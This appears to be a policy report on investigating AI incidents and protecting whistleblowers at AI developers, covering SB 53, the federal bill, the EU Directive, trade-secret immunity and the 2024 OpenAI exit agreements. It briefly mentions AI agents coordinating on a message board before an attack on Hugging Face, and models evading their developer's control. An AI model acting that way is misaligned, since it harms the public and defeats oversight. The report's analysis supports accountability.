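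Legal powers can't recover records that nobody kept. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running and overwrote the recording of the accident, because it stored only two hours of sound. An AI investigation agency would therefore need rules on how long developers must keep agent logs, as well as the power to demand the logs.

Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. This makes companies and witnesses more willing to cooperate, because the Board's conclusion about the cause can't be read to a jury. Under NTSB regulations, litigants can still use investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about facts. If Congress adopted the same rule for AI incidents, a plaintiff suing a developer could use the agency's timeline but would have to hire experts to prove what caused the incident.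 The rule wouldn't clearly apply to a state seeking penalties or an injunction, as California is seeking over the Hugging Face attack, so a new law should specify whether it does.

Congress could also choose a weaker body without subpoena power, such as the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major hacks. The board's 2024 report on the theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's servers still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft cooperated, and had good reason to, because the government was a major customer. The board was also easy to stop. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies.

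## Taking a disclosure from an insider

An insider can report an incident that the company never disclosed, or tell investigators about logs they didn't know to ask for. The first person to hear from an insider might be a state lawyer, an official at the EU AI Office, a congressional aide, a journalist or an outside evaluator. That person should set up safe contact, get the source an independent lawyer, and settle who should receive the report and what the source may hand over. They should check the story only after these steps, without exposing the source, and then report back. A source who gives documents to the wrong person at the start may lose legal protection they could easily have kept.

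### Safe contact and independent advice

The source should write from a personal device and not over the company's network, because employers can usually monitor work laptops and accounts. The recipient's first reply should explain this and ask the source not to collect any more documents yet.

The regulator should ask whom the source has already told. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers it studied made their first report inside the organisation. If a source at an AI developer has done the same, several managers may be able to guess who went to the regulator, and anonymity will protect the source much less.

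An anonymous letter is hard to investigate because nobody can ask the writer questions. The EU AI Office's online reporting tool lets sources answer follow-up questions and get updates while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

The source needs a lawyer who works for neither the company nor the government. The company's lawyers represent the company, which can decide to use or publish what an employee tells them, and the agency's lawyers represent the agency. An independent lawyer can also pass on a report without naming the client.

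*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two services for insiders at AI companies. One is a directory of lawyers, many of whom work for free. The other, Third Opinion, lets insiders ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information, which could help someone who isn't sure how worrying a test result is. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, runs both services. Beri and Baker want a government whistleblower office to offer similar advice. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Someone under that much stress may make poor decisions, so the recipient shouldn't press for documents or a signed statement in the first conversation.

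### Choosing a channel

Whistleblower laws protect only reports made to certain recipients, so the source and their lawyer should choose one of those recipients before sharing any details. Three laws and one pending bill matter most for AI developers.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another such employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
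| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee in California | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague who can investigate or correct it, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI | A regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act on it |
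| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | An internal channel, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited circumstances |

All four protect a source who turns out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. Only SB 53 and the federal bill expressly protect reports of a danger that involves no violation of law.

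The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets a high threshold for insider disclosures. The danger must meet the definition of catastrophic risk used in the law's incident-reporting rules. The harm must come from a single incident, and a fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

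SB 53 also makes some broken promises illegal. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the safety framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about it. An employee who reports that such a company released a model in breach of its framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, and section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this lets any employee correct the company's public safety claims, but only by telling the authorities or someone inside the company.

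Section 1102.5 also protects people whose job is to report problems and people the employer merely suspects of reporting, according to the text on Tofigh Law's website. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that it forbids retaliation against an employee because a relative spoke up. That could matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI.

A source can easily pick the wrong recipient. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, but an Anthropic employee who took a concern to them would have no clear protection under either California law, because METR is neither a public body nor part of Anthropic's management. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient for warnings about dangers that break no law. A source is safer going to the attorney general than to METR or the Office of Emergency Services.

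None of the three American texts protects a source who goes to a journalist. The EU Directive does if earlier reports led to no proper action, or if the source reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities won't act. Whistleblower advocates disagree about whether the US should copy this. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill should protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that analysis, advise against such protection in their own guide, published the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the US. They overstate this, since federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who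 had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights.

### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let a worker who suffers retaliation complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. A worker who wins would get their job back, double back pay and legal costs. An employer couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

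Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower wouldn't have to prove that anyone broke the law and would only need to act in good faith. The first part is right, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is harder to show than good faith.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that it makes a whistleblower show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a superficial one. The problem is probably smaller than they suggest, because the bill also covers conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would only have to show that her view of the response was reasonable. But an employee on one team often can't see what the rest of the company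 is doing about a danger, so deleting the phrase would still help. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, since it covers only federal ones.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. Like the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first, and a member would have to reintroduce it. Its support in both parties should help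 it survive the change of majority.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken SB 53. It would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues note that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws. If the original version passed, section 1102.5 would still protect Californians who reported violations of the new federal rules, but SB 53's protection for people who report dangers that break no law would be at greater risk.

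### The EU Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may take longer to put this into national law. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Koch's view that existing EU protections for reports about product safety may have covered some AI concerns before August.

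The Directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule as well as conduct that breaks it. This might protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act was meant to prevent but doesn't expressly forbid. The protection is less certain than it would be under a clause that explicitly covered reports of danger, because the source's lawyer would have to show which rule's purpose the company had defeated.

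An engineer in San Francisco can report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the Office can keep her name secret. If her American employer fires her, however, the Office can't get her job back, and she would struggle to enforce the EU Whistleblower Directive against the company.

### Three cases

Suppose a large frontier developer in California also sells its model in the EU. Its published safety summary leaves out a test in which the model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon. A researcher on the company's safety team wants to report the danger and the false summary. So does an evaluator employed by an outside firm that helped run the test. A product engineer at the developer finds that the chatbot's first-aid feature sometimes gives dangerously wrong advice. No statute or rule forbids the feature, and each wrong answer puts only one person at risk.

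| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes, for the danger and the false summary | Yes, for the false summary | Yes, for the danger if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond properly, and for the summary if it breaks federal law | Yes if the omission breaches the AI Act, but hard to enforce from California |
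| Contracted evaluator | No | Against his own firm, not the developer | Against his own firm, not the developer | Yes on the same condition, and against both companies, but hard to enforce from California |
| Product engineer | No | No | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond properly | Probably not |

The researcher's protection under section 1102.5 depends on the false summary. If the company had published the test result, followed its framework and released the model anyway, SB 53 would be her only protection in force in California.

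The developer doesn't employ the evaluator, but it could still retaliate by demanding that his firm take him off the project or by ending its work with the firm. Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point to *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies also protects the employees of those companies' contractors. The EU Directive already counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. The federal bill covers independent contractors, so it would protect a freelancer whom the developer hired directly, but California law would not protect him unless a court treated him as an employee.

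The product engineer's lawyer should still check whether the company has broken a law. If its advertising calls the first-aid feature reliable while its own tests show otherwise, the advertising may be deceptive, and section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting it. It makes little sense for her protection to depend on the advertising when the danger to users is the same either way. New York's whistleblower law is better here because it covers a danger of significant harm to even one person, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

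### What the source may lawfully bring

The recipient should first ask what the source remembers, including who attended a meeting, which system holds a log and how soon that system will delete the log. The recipient should then ask for documents, but only those the source already has for their job. The source should not take model weights, bulk customer conversations or anything they would have to bypass a security control to reach. If a document may contain legal advice to the company, the agency should pass it to a lawyer who isn't working on the case, because a judge could remove investigators who have read privileged material.

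Government investigators shouldn't ask the source to collect more files. A private person who searches files at the government's request may count as its agent under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and a court could then exclude the evidence. It is usually better to ask the source what the files are called and demand them from the company. If a log is about to be deleted, the agency can send the company a preservation letter that covers many more records than that log.

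Many sources worry about disclosing trade secrets, because almost anything useful about a frontier model could be one. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them immunity from federal and state trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers have to mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that fails to do so can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from that worker.

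The immunity has four important limits:

- It covers suspected violations of law, so it probably doesn't extend to a safety researcher who gives California's attorney general trade secrets about a lawful danger, even though SB 53 protects her from retaliation.
- The EU AI Office isn't a federal, state or local authority, so an American who sends it trade secrets may not have immunity under US law.
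- It doesn't excuse breaking into files.
- It is a defence that the source may have to prove. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A judge refused to dismiss the trade secret claim against him because the facts supporting his immunity weren't yet established.

A source can avoid much of this risk by leaving the secrets out. For example, a source can warn an official that "the model gave working instructions in seven of ten attempts" without explaining how the company trained it. This is especially sensible under section 1102.5, which doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of a trade secret. The EU Directive, by contrast, removes liability for disclosing trade secrets if the source reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach and didn't commit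 a crime to get the information.

### Checking the story without exposing the source

Investigators can accidentally reveal a source while trying to confirm what the source told them. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, anonymously sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The Intercept gave the government a copy while checking the report. The copy had creases, suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

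An AI developer can do the same with its own access records. Suppose 400 employees opened a safety report but only nine opened its appendix. Quoting the appendix would cut the list of suspects to nine, and if only one of them has complained to a manager, the company will probably guess that this person was the source. Requesting every biological weapons evaluation from the past year, without using the project's internal name, would be much safer. Investigators should also interview the source the same way as everyone else on the team, so that the interview doesn't stand out. If the source is one of the people who raised concerns, investigators shouldn't ask the company to list those people, as Alabama did.

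Outside records are a good way to test a tip. If the source says that an agent entered another company's server on a certain date, investigators can confirm it from that company's logs without contacting the developer. Ganz and Koch argue that agencies need access to AI experts to evaluate disclosures.

The receiving agency also has to protect the report after it arrives. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, but lets the attorney general share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the risk of exposing the source, so the attorney general should adopt a rule of removing names and identifying details before sharing a report.

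### Feedback

A source who hears nothing may assume that nobody is acting and go to the press. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give monthly updates to any employee who reports through its anonymous internal channel. Every quarter, the developer must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except those a report accuses. The state attorney general has no similar duty to update a source. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed, but sources won't learn from it what happened to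 their own reports. Agencies often can't discuss an open investigation, though they can confirm that someone with the right expertise has read the report and say when the case closes.

### What 30 cases show

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from the lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, cover 15 industries and mostly come from the US. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they couldn't establish a fact, they gave a range.

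| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Why did they report? | At least 87% had a moral motive, 33% a grudge and 27% a financial motive; many had more than one |
| Where did they report? | Half went outside the organisation at first; at least 83% had done so by their last report |
| Did they stay anonymous? | 13% sought anonymity, and half of those later lost it |
| Did they suffer retaliation? | 57–67% did; 20–30% were dismissed unfairly |
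| Did anyone threaten to kill them? | 13–23% received death threats |
| What happened to their careers? | Harm in 43–57% of cases, benefit in 17–30% |

Three of the four confirmed cases of death threats involved employees of private companies. Beri and Baker recommend offering witness protection when someone threatens violence. A tip-taker should at least ask about threats in the first conversation.

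These percentages don't show what a typical whistleblower can expect. The lists contain well-known people whose reports succeeded, so they leave out people who were ignored or stayed silent. Retaliation also makes a better news story, so it is probably more common among famous cases. Anonymous sources rarely become famous, so the study probably understates how many people seek anonymity. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, four death threats would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

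The finding on motives is more credible because it agrees with the study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though they could collect a share of the money recovered. The large minority with a grudge can still have accurate evidence, such as a copy of a test result, so investigators should check the evidence before worrying about the motive.

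### Whether to pay for information

The federal bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. The model for paying them is the programme run by the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker credit the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, and recommend a higher percentage for AI unless the penalties are very large. They argue that breaking an AI law could be extremely profitable and that an insider may be giving up an unusually lucrative career. They also cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

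One objection is that rewards attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, and critics say that only 30 to 50 staff sort through the tips, or about 500 or more each. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm unless they lead to penalties. They are right about companies' incentives to obey the law, but they understate the burden on an agency with few AI experts, where a useful tip could wait for months.

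Another objection to rewards is that money could displace moral motives, though the experimental evidence conflicts. A reward also makes it easy for the company's lawyers to attack the source's credibility if the source testifies. Beri and Baker warn that a very generous scheme might make companies resist other regulation, such as audits, and suggest that introducing one gradually may work better.

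A reward set as a percentage of the penalty would fit current AI laws badly. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the SEC's highest rate, 30%, would yield at most $300,000 per violation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so that reward would replace less than seven months of pay for an engineer who lost her job. If the danger is lawful, there is no penalty and therefore no reward.

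Rewards therefore seem worthwhile for offences with large penalties, if the agency has the staff to handle the tips. For warnings about dangers that break no law, paying the source's legal costs and replacing lost income would be better, and would give the source less reason to exaggerate. Some insiders can already seek rewards under other laws. As Anthropic moves towards selling shares to the public, an employee who finds that it has misled investors about safety could go to the SEC. Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, may also pay a whistleblower if a company cheats on a federal contract.

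### Is SB 53 too narrow?

The Institute for Law & AI has two main criticisms of SB 53's employee provisions. First, the definition of who can report a danger that breaks no law is unclear. It might cover only part of a company's safety team, and it excludes contractors, who often do safety testing. Second, the threshold for reporting is very high. An employee would have to estimate whether a new kind of risk could hurt more than 50 people in one incident, and might stay silent if she wasn't sure.

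The threshold could leave an insider with little protection for an accurate warning. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who had reported it to the attorney general then would have struggled to argue that it threatened more than 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. She would have had little protection unless she could point to a law that the agents or the company had broken.

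SB 53's coverage can reasonably be defended. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that the people responsible for these risks are often best placed to judge them, which should make their reports more useful. It also thinks the wording covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. And section 1102.5 already protects everyone else who reports a violation. These points justify limiting which employees are covered better than they justify excluding contractors, who may do exactly the same work. The law could also protect warnings of smaller disasters with little downside, since the attorney general can set aside weak reports.

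Critics also point out that the penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. Defenders can reply that an employee may also sue for damages and ask a judge for a quick order to reverse the retaliation, and that SB 53 puts part of the burden of proof on the employer.

Employers worry that a report to a regulator could expose trade secrets to rivals through a leak or a public records request. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, and federal immunity applies only to disclosures made in confidence. Regulators can reduce the remaining risk of a leak by accepting a description of the danger first and asking for technical details only if they need them.

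Security is a more serious concern, because a report might describe how to make a weapon or steal a model's weights, and government systems are attractive targets for hackers. Agencies should keep such material on isolated systems and tell sources not to send dangerous instructions at all. But silence also harms security, because an employee may be the only person willing to say that the weights are poorly protected. That is presumably why the federal bill covers security lapses as well as dangers to the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

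## Pressure on witnesses and how investigators can counter it

An insider who has chosen a protected channel may still stop talking, or leave things out, if speaking could cost her a job, shares or the right to stay in the country. Much of this pressure is lawful, and some has an ordinary business purpose, since developers need to protect secrets and defend themselves in court. An investigator has to identify the kind of pressure a witness faces before deciding whether to challenge it or plan around it.

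| Mechanism | Is it lawful? | How an investigator would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that forbid disclosure or criticism | Usually, but not if they block reports of violations to the authorities | Request every version of the company's employment and exit agreements, and ask leavers what they had to sign |
| Control of equity | Unsettled for shares that someone has already earned; unlawful as punishment for a protected disclosure | Compare the people invited to each share sale with the people who raised concerns |
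| Leak inquiries and device searches | Usually, if there is a real leak to trace | Request the memo that opened the inquiry, the search terms and the list of people questioned |
| Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics | Yes, if they seek evidence relevant to a real case; a judge can narrow or cancel them | Ask the critics, because subpoenas rarely appear in the court file |
| References and visa status | A company may decline to give a reference or end a visa sponsorship, but not as punishment for a protected disclosure | Ask would-be employers what they heard, and check the dates of sponsorship decisions |
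| Threats of violence | Never | Ask the witness, and save the messages |

Pressure from visa status may be the hardest of these to detect, because it can affect what a witness tells an investigator without her manager ever mentioning it. Many AI researchers in the US hold H-1B visas, which require an employer as sponsor. A researcher who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The US has a visa for informants, but it is limited to 250 people a year and meant for cases about organised crime and terrorism, so it wouldn't help a witness in an FTC inquiry.

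Investigators should refer threats of violence to the police on the day the witness reports them. Beri and Baker confirmed such threats in four of their 30 cases.

### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company even on the basis of public facts alone. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, which protected particular information.

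The fullest account of the OpenAI case is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger whistleblower protections. OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees for life from criticising the company or doing anything that might damage its finances or reputation. It also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Terms of this kind appear to go back to 2017.

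On 11 May, Kokotajlo wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, so giving it up would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman said that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved documents containing the clause, though he may not have read it. OpenAI dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from them, except where both sides had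 promised not to criticise each other.

OpenAI also told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested equity. The threat may still have worked. Mowshowitz observed that outsiders did not know about the terms because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, and a company does not need to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. Investigators should ask companies for the agreements, because people who signed a secret agreement may be afraid to mention it.

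On 4 June, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to promise to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, set up an anonymous reporting process, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the signatories for free. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its hotline for anonymous concerns. Google did not comment.

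Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name, and he still works there. The anonymous signatures are good evidence that OpenAI staff feared punishment, but not that the company would have punished them.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company had imposed onerous non-disparagement terms, made employees give up the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected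 employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The complaint had strong precedents. In 2023, the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million, partly because it had required about 400 departing employees to declare, before receiving deferred compensation, that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. In the same month, it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, for exit agreements in which departing employees gave up whistleblower rewards. Monolith was privately held, so OpenAI's private status would not have exempted it from the rule. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint, but the SEC has not announced any action.

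### What has changed since

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and says employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI mainly objects that the protections may be voluntary and not legally binding, and that the company could use legal privilege to keep an investigation's findings secret. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

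Other developers have done less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, scores companies on whether they have said their agreements can't be used to stop safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. A company may have scored 0 only because it has published nothing, but its employees still can't rely on a protection they haven't seen.

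California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to block the disclosures that the law protects, but those don't include disclosures to the press. An agreement that stops a former employee from telling a reporter about a danger that breaks no law could still be enforceable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), written by two whistleblower lawyers, therefore overstates the law when it says that SB 53 bans confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly.

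Federal law does not yet include the protections in Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that had campaigned for SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and it received a subpoena too. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin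 waited to speak publicly until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the list of nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15* on his blog thezvi. Six of them concern Musk, Meta or the February 2025 bid to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which are much broader, OpenAI requested documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance, and "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

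Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing who funded it, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said that subpoenas are routine in litigation, and that "all" is standard wording that lawyers on both sides then narrow. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called before the visit to Calvin's home.

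Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received similar demands in Oklahoma. He said neither he nor the group was involved in Musk's case, while Kwon said the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were then deciding whether to allow the restructuring.

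Some of OpenAI's suspicions rested on little evidence. It suspected that another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, had links to Musk partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder reports that the elderly owners said the company's name came from the street's former name.

OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was secretly funding its critics, because it had countersued him in April 2025 and the answer was relevant to the case. The countersuit doesn't explain the request about SB 53, which covers every document about the bill and mentions Musk only as one example. The breadth and timing of that request support Calvin's claim that OpenAI meant to intimidate, but breadth alone is weak evidence, since Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI was also overbroad. Nobody has published an internal OpenAI message showing why it made the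 request.

The burden of a broad subpoena depends on who receives it. OpenAI could afford to bargain over Alabama's demands, but a nonprofit with three employees may struggle to pay a lawyer to do the same. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The group objected in writing and handed over nothing. Under federal rules, OpenAI then needed a judge's order to enforce the subpoena, and it never asked for one. Encode would have had a good defence, because the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) that the First Amendment can protect a campaign's internal messages from discovery.

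These subpoenas also threatened people who had never received one. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his messages with former OpenAI employees. If Encode had complied, OpenAI could have learned which former staff were talking to critics. Groups that advise whistleblowers should keep as few identifying records as they can and refer sources to independent lawyers, whose conversations with clients are much harder to obtain.

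### Leak inquiries and personal phones

A developer that never investigated leaks would be easy to steal from. In October 2026, the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. He has not been convicted.

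An inquiry into a leak can reveal which employees have been talking to regulators, journalists or outside safety researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones during a leak inquiry that ended in their dismissal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal accounts, including text messages. The exception is material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and the employer may use it only for that investigation. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI argued that section 980 prevented it from collecting its employees' messages on X, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*.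 Judge Wang ordered it to produce some of them anyway. OpenAI's requests for researchers' phones are consistent with that argument if the exception covered the phones, which depends on how much evidence it had against each researcher before it asked.

The scope of a company's leak inquiry is the best clue to its purpose. If 60 people had seen the leaked design and the company questioned only the four who had complained about safety, it should have to explain why. Investigators should also look at the search terms the company used. A search for the name of the leaked project is easy to justify, but a search for "attorney general" suggests that someone was looking for whistleblowers.

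An employee asked to unlock a phone should ask to speak to a lawyer first, because the phone may hold messages to that lawyer or to an agency. If the exception applies, the company may be entitled to dismiss her for refusing.

### Laws against obstructing witnesses

Three federal criminal statutes and the SEC's rule cover the most serious pressure. Each has an element that ordinary workplace pressure usually lacks.

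| Law | What the authorities must prove | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1505 | Someone tried to obstruct a pending federal agency proceeding or congressional inquiry, by threats or with an improper purpose | A pending federal proceeding, or proof that the pressure was aimed at it |
| 18 U.S.C. 1512(b) | Someone knowingly threatened, misled or corruptly persuaded another person, intending to affect evidence in a federal proceeding or to stop a report of a federal crime to federal officers | Proof of that intent |
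| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Someone knowingly harmed a person, for example by costing them their job, in retaliation for truthfully telling a federal law enforcement officer about a possible federal crime | A report of a crime to a federal officer |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Someone took any action to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation | A connection with securities law |

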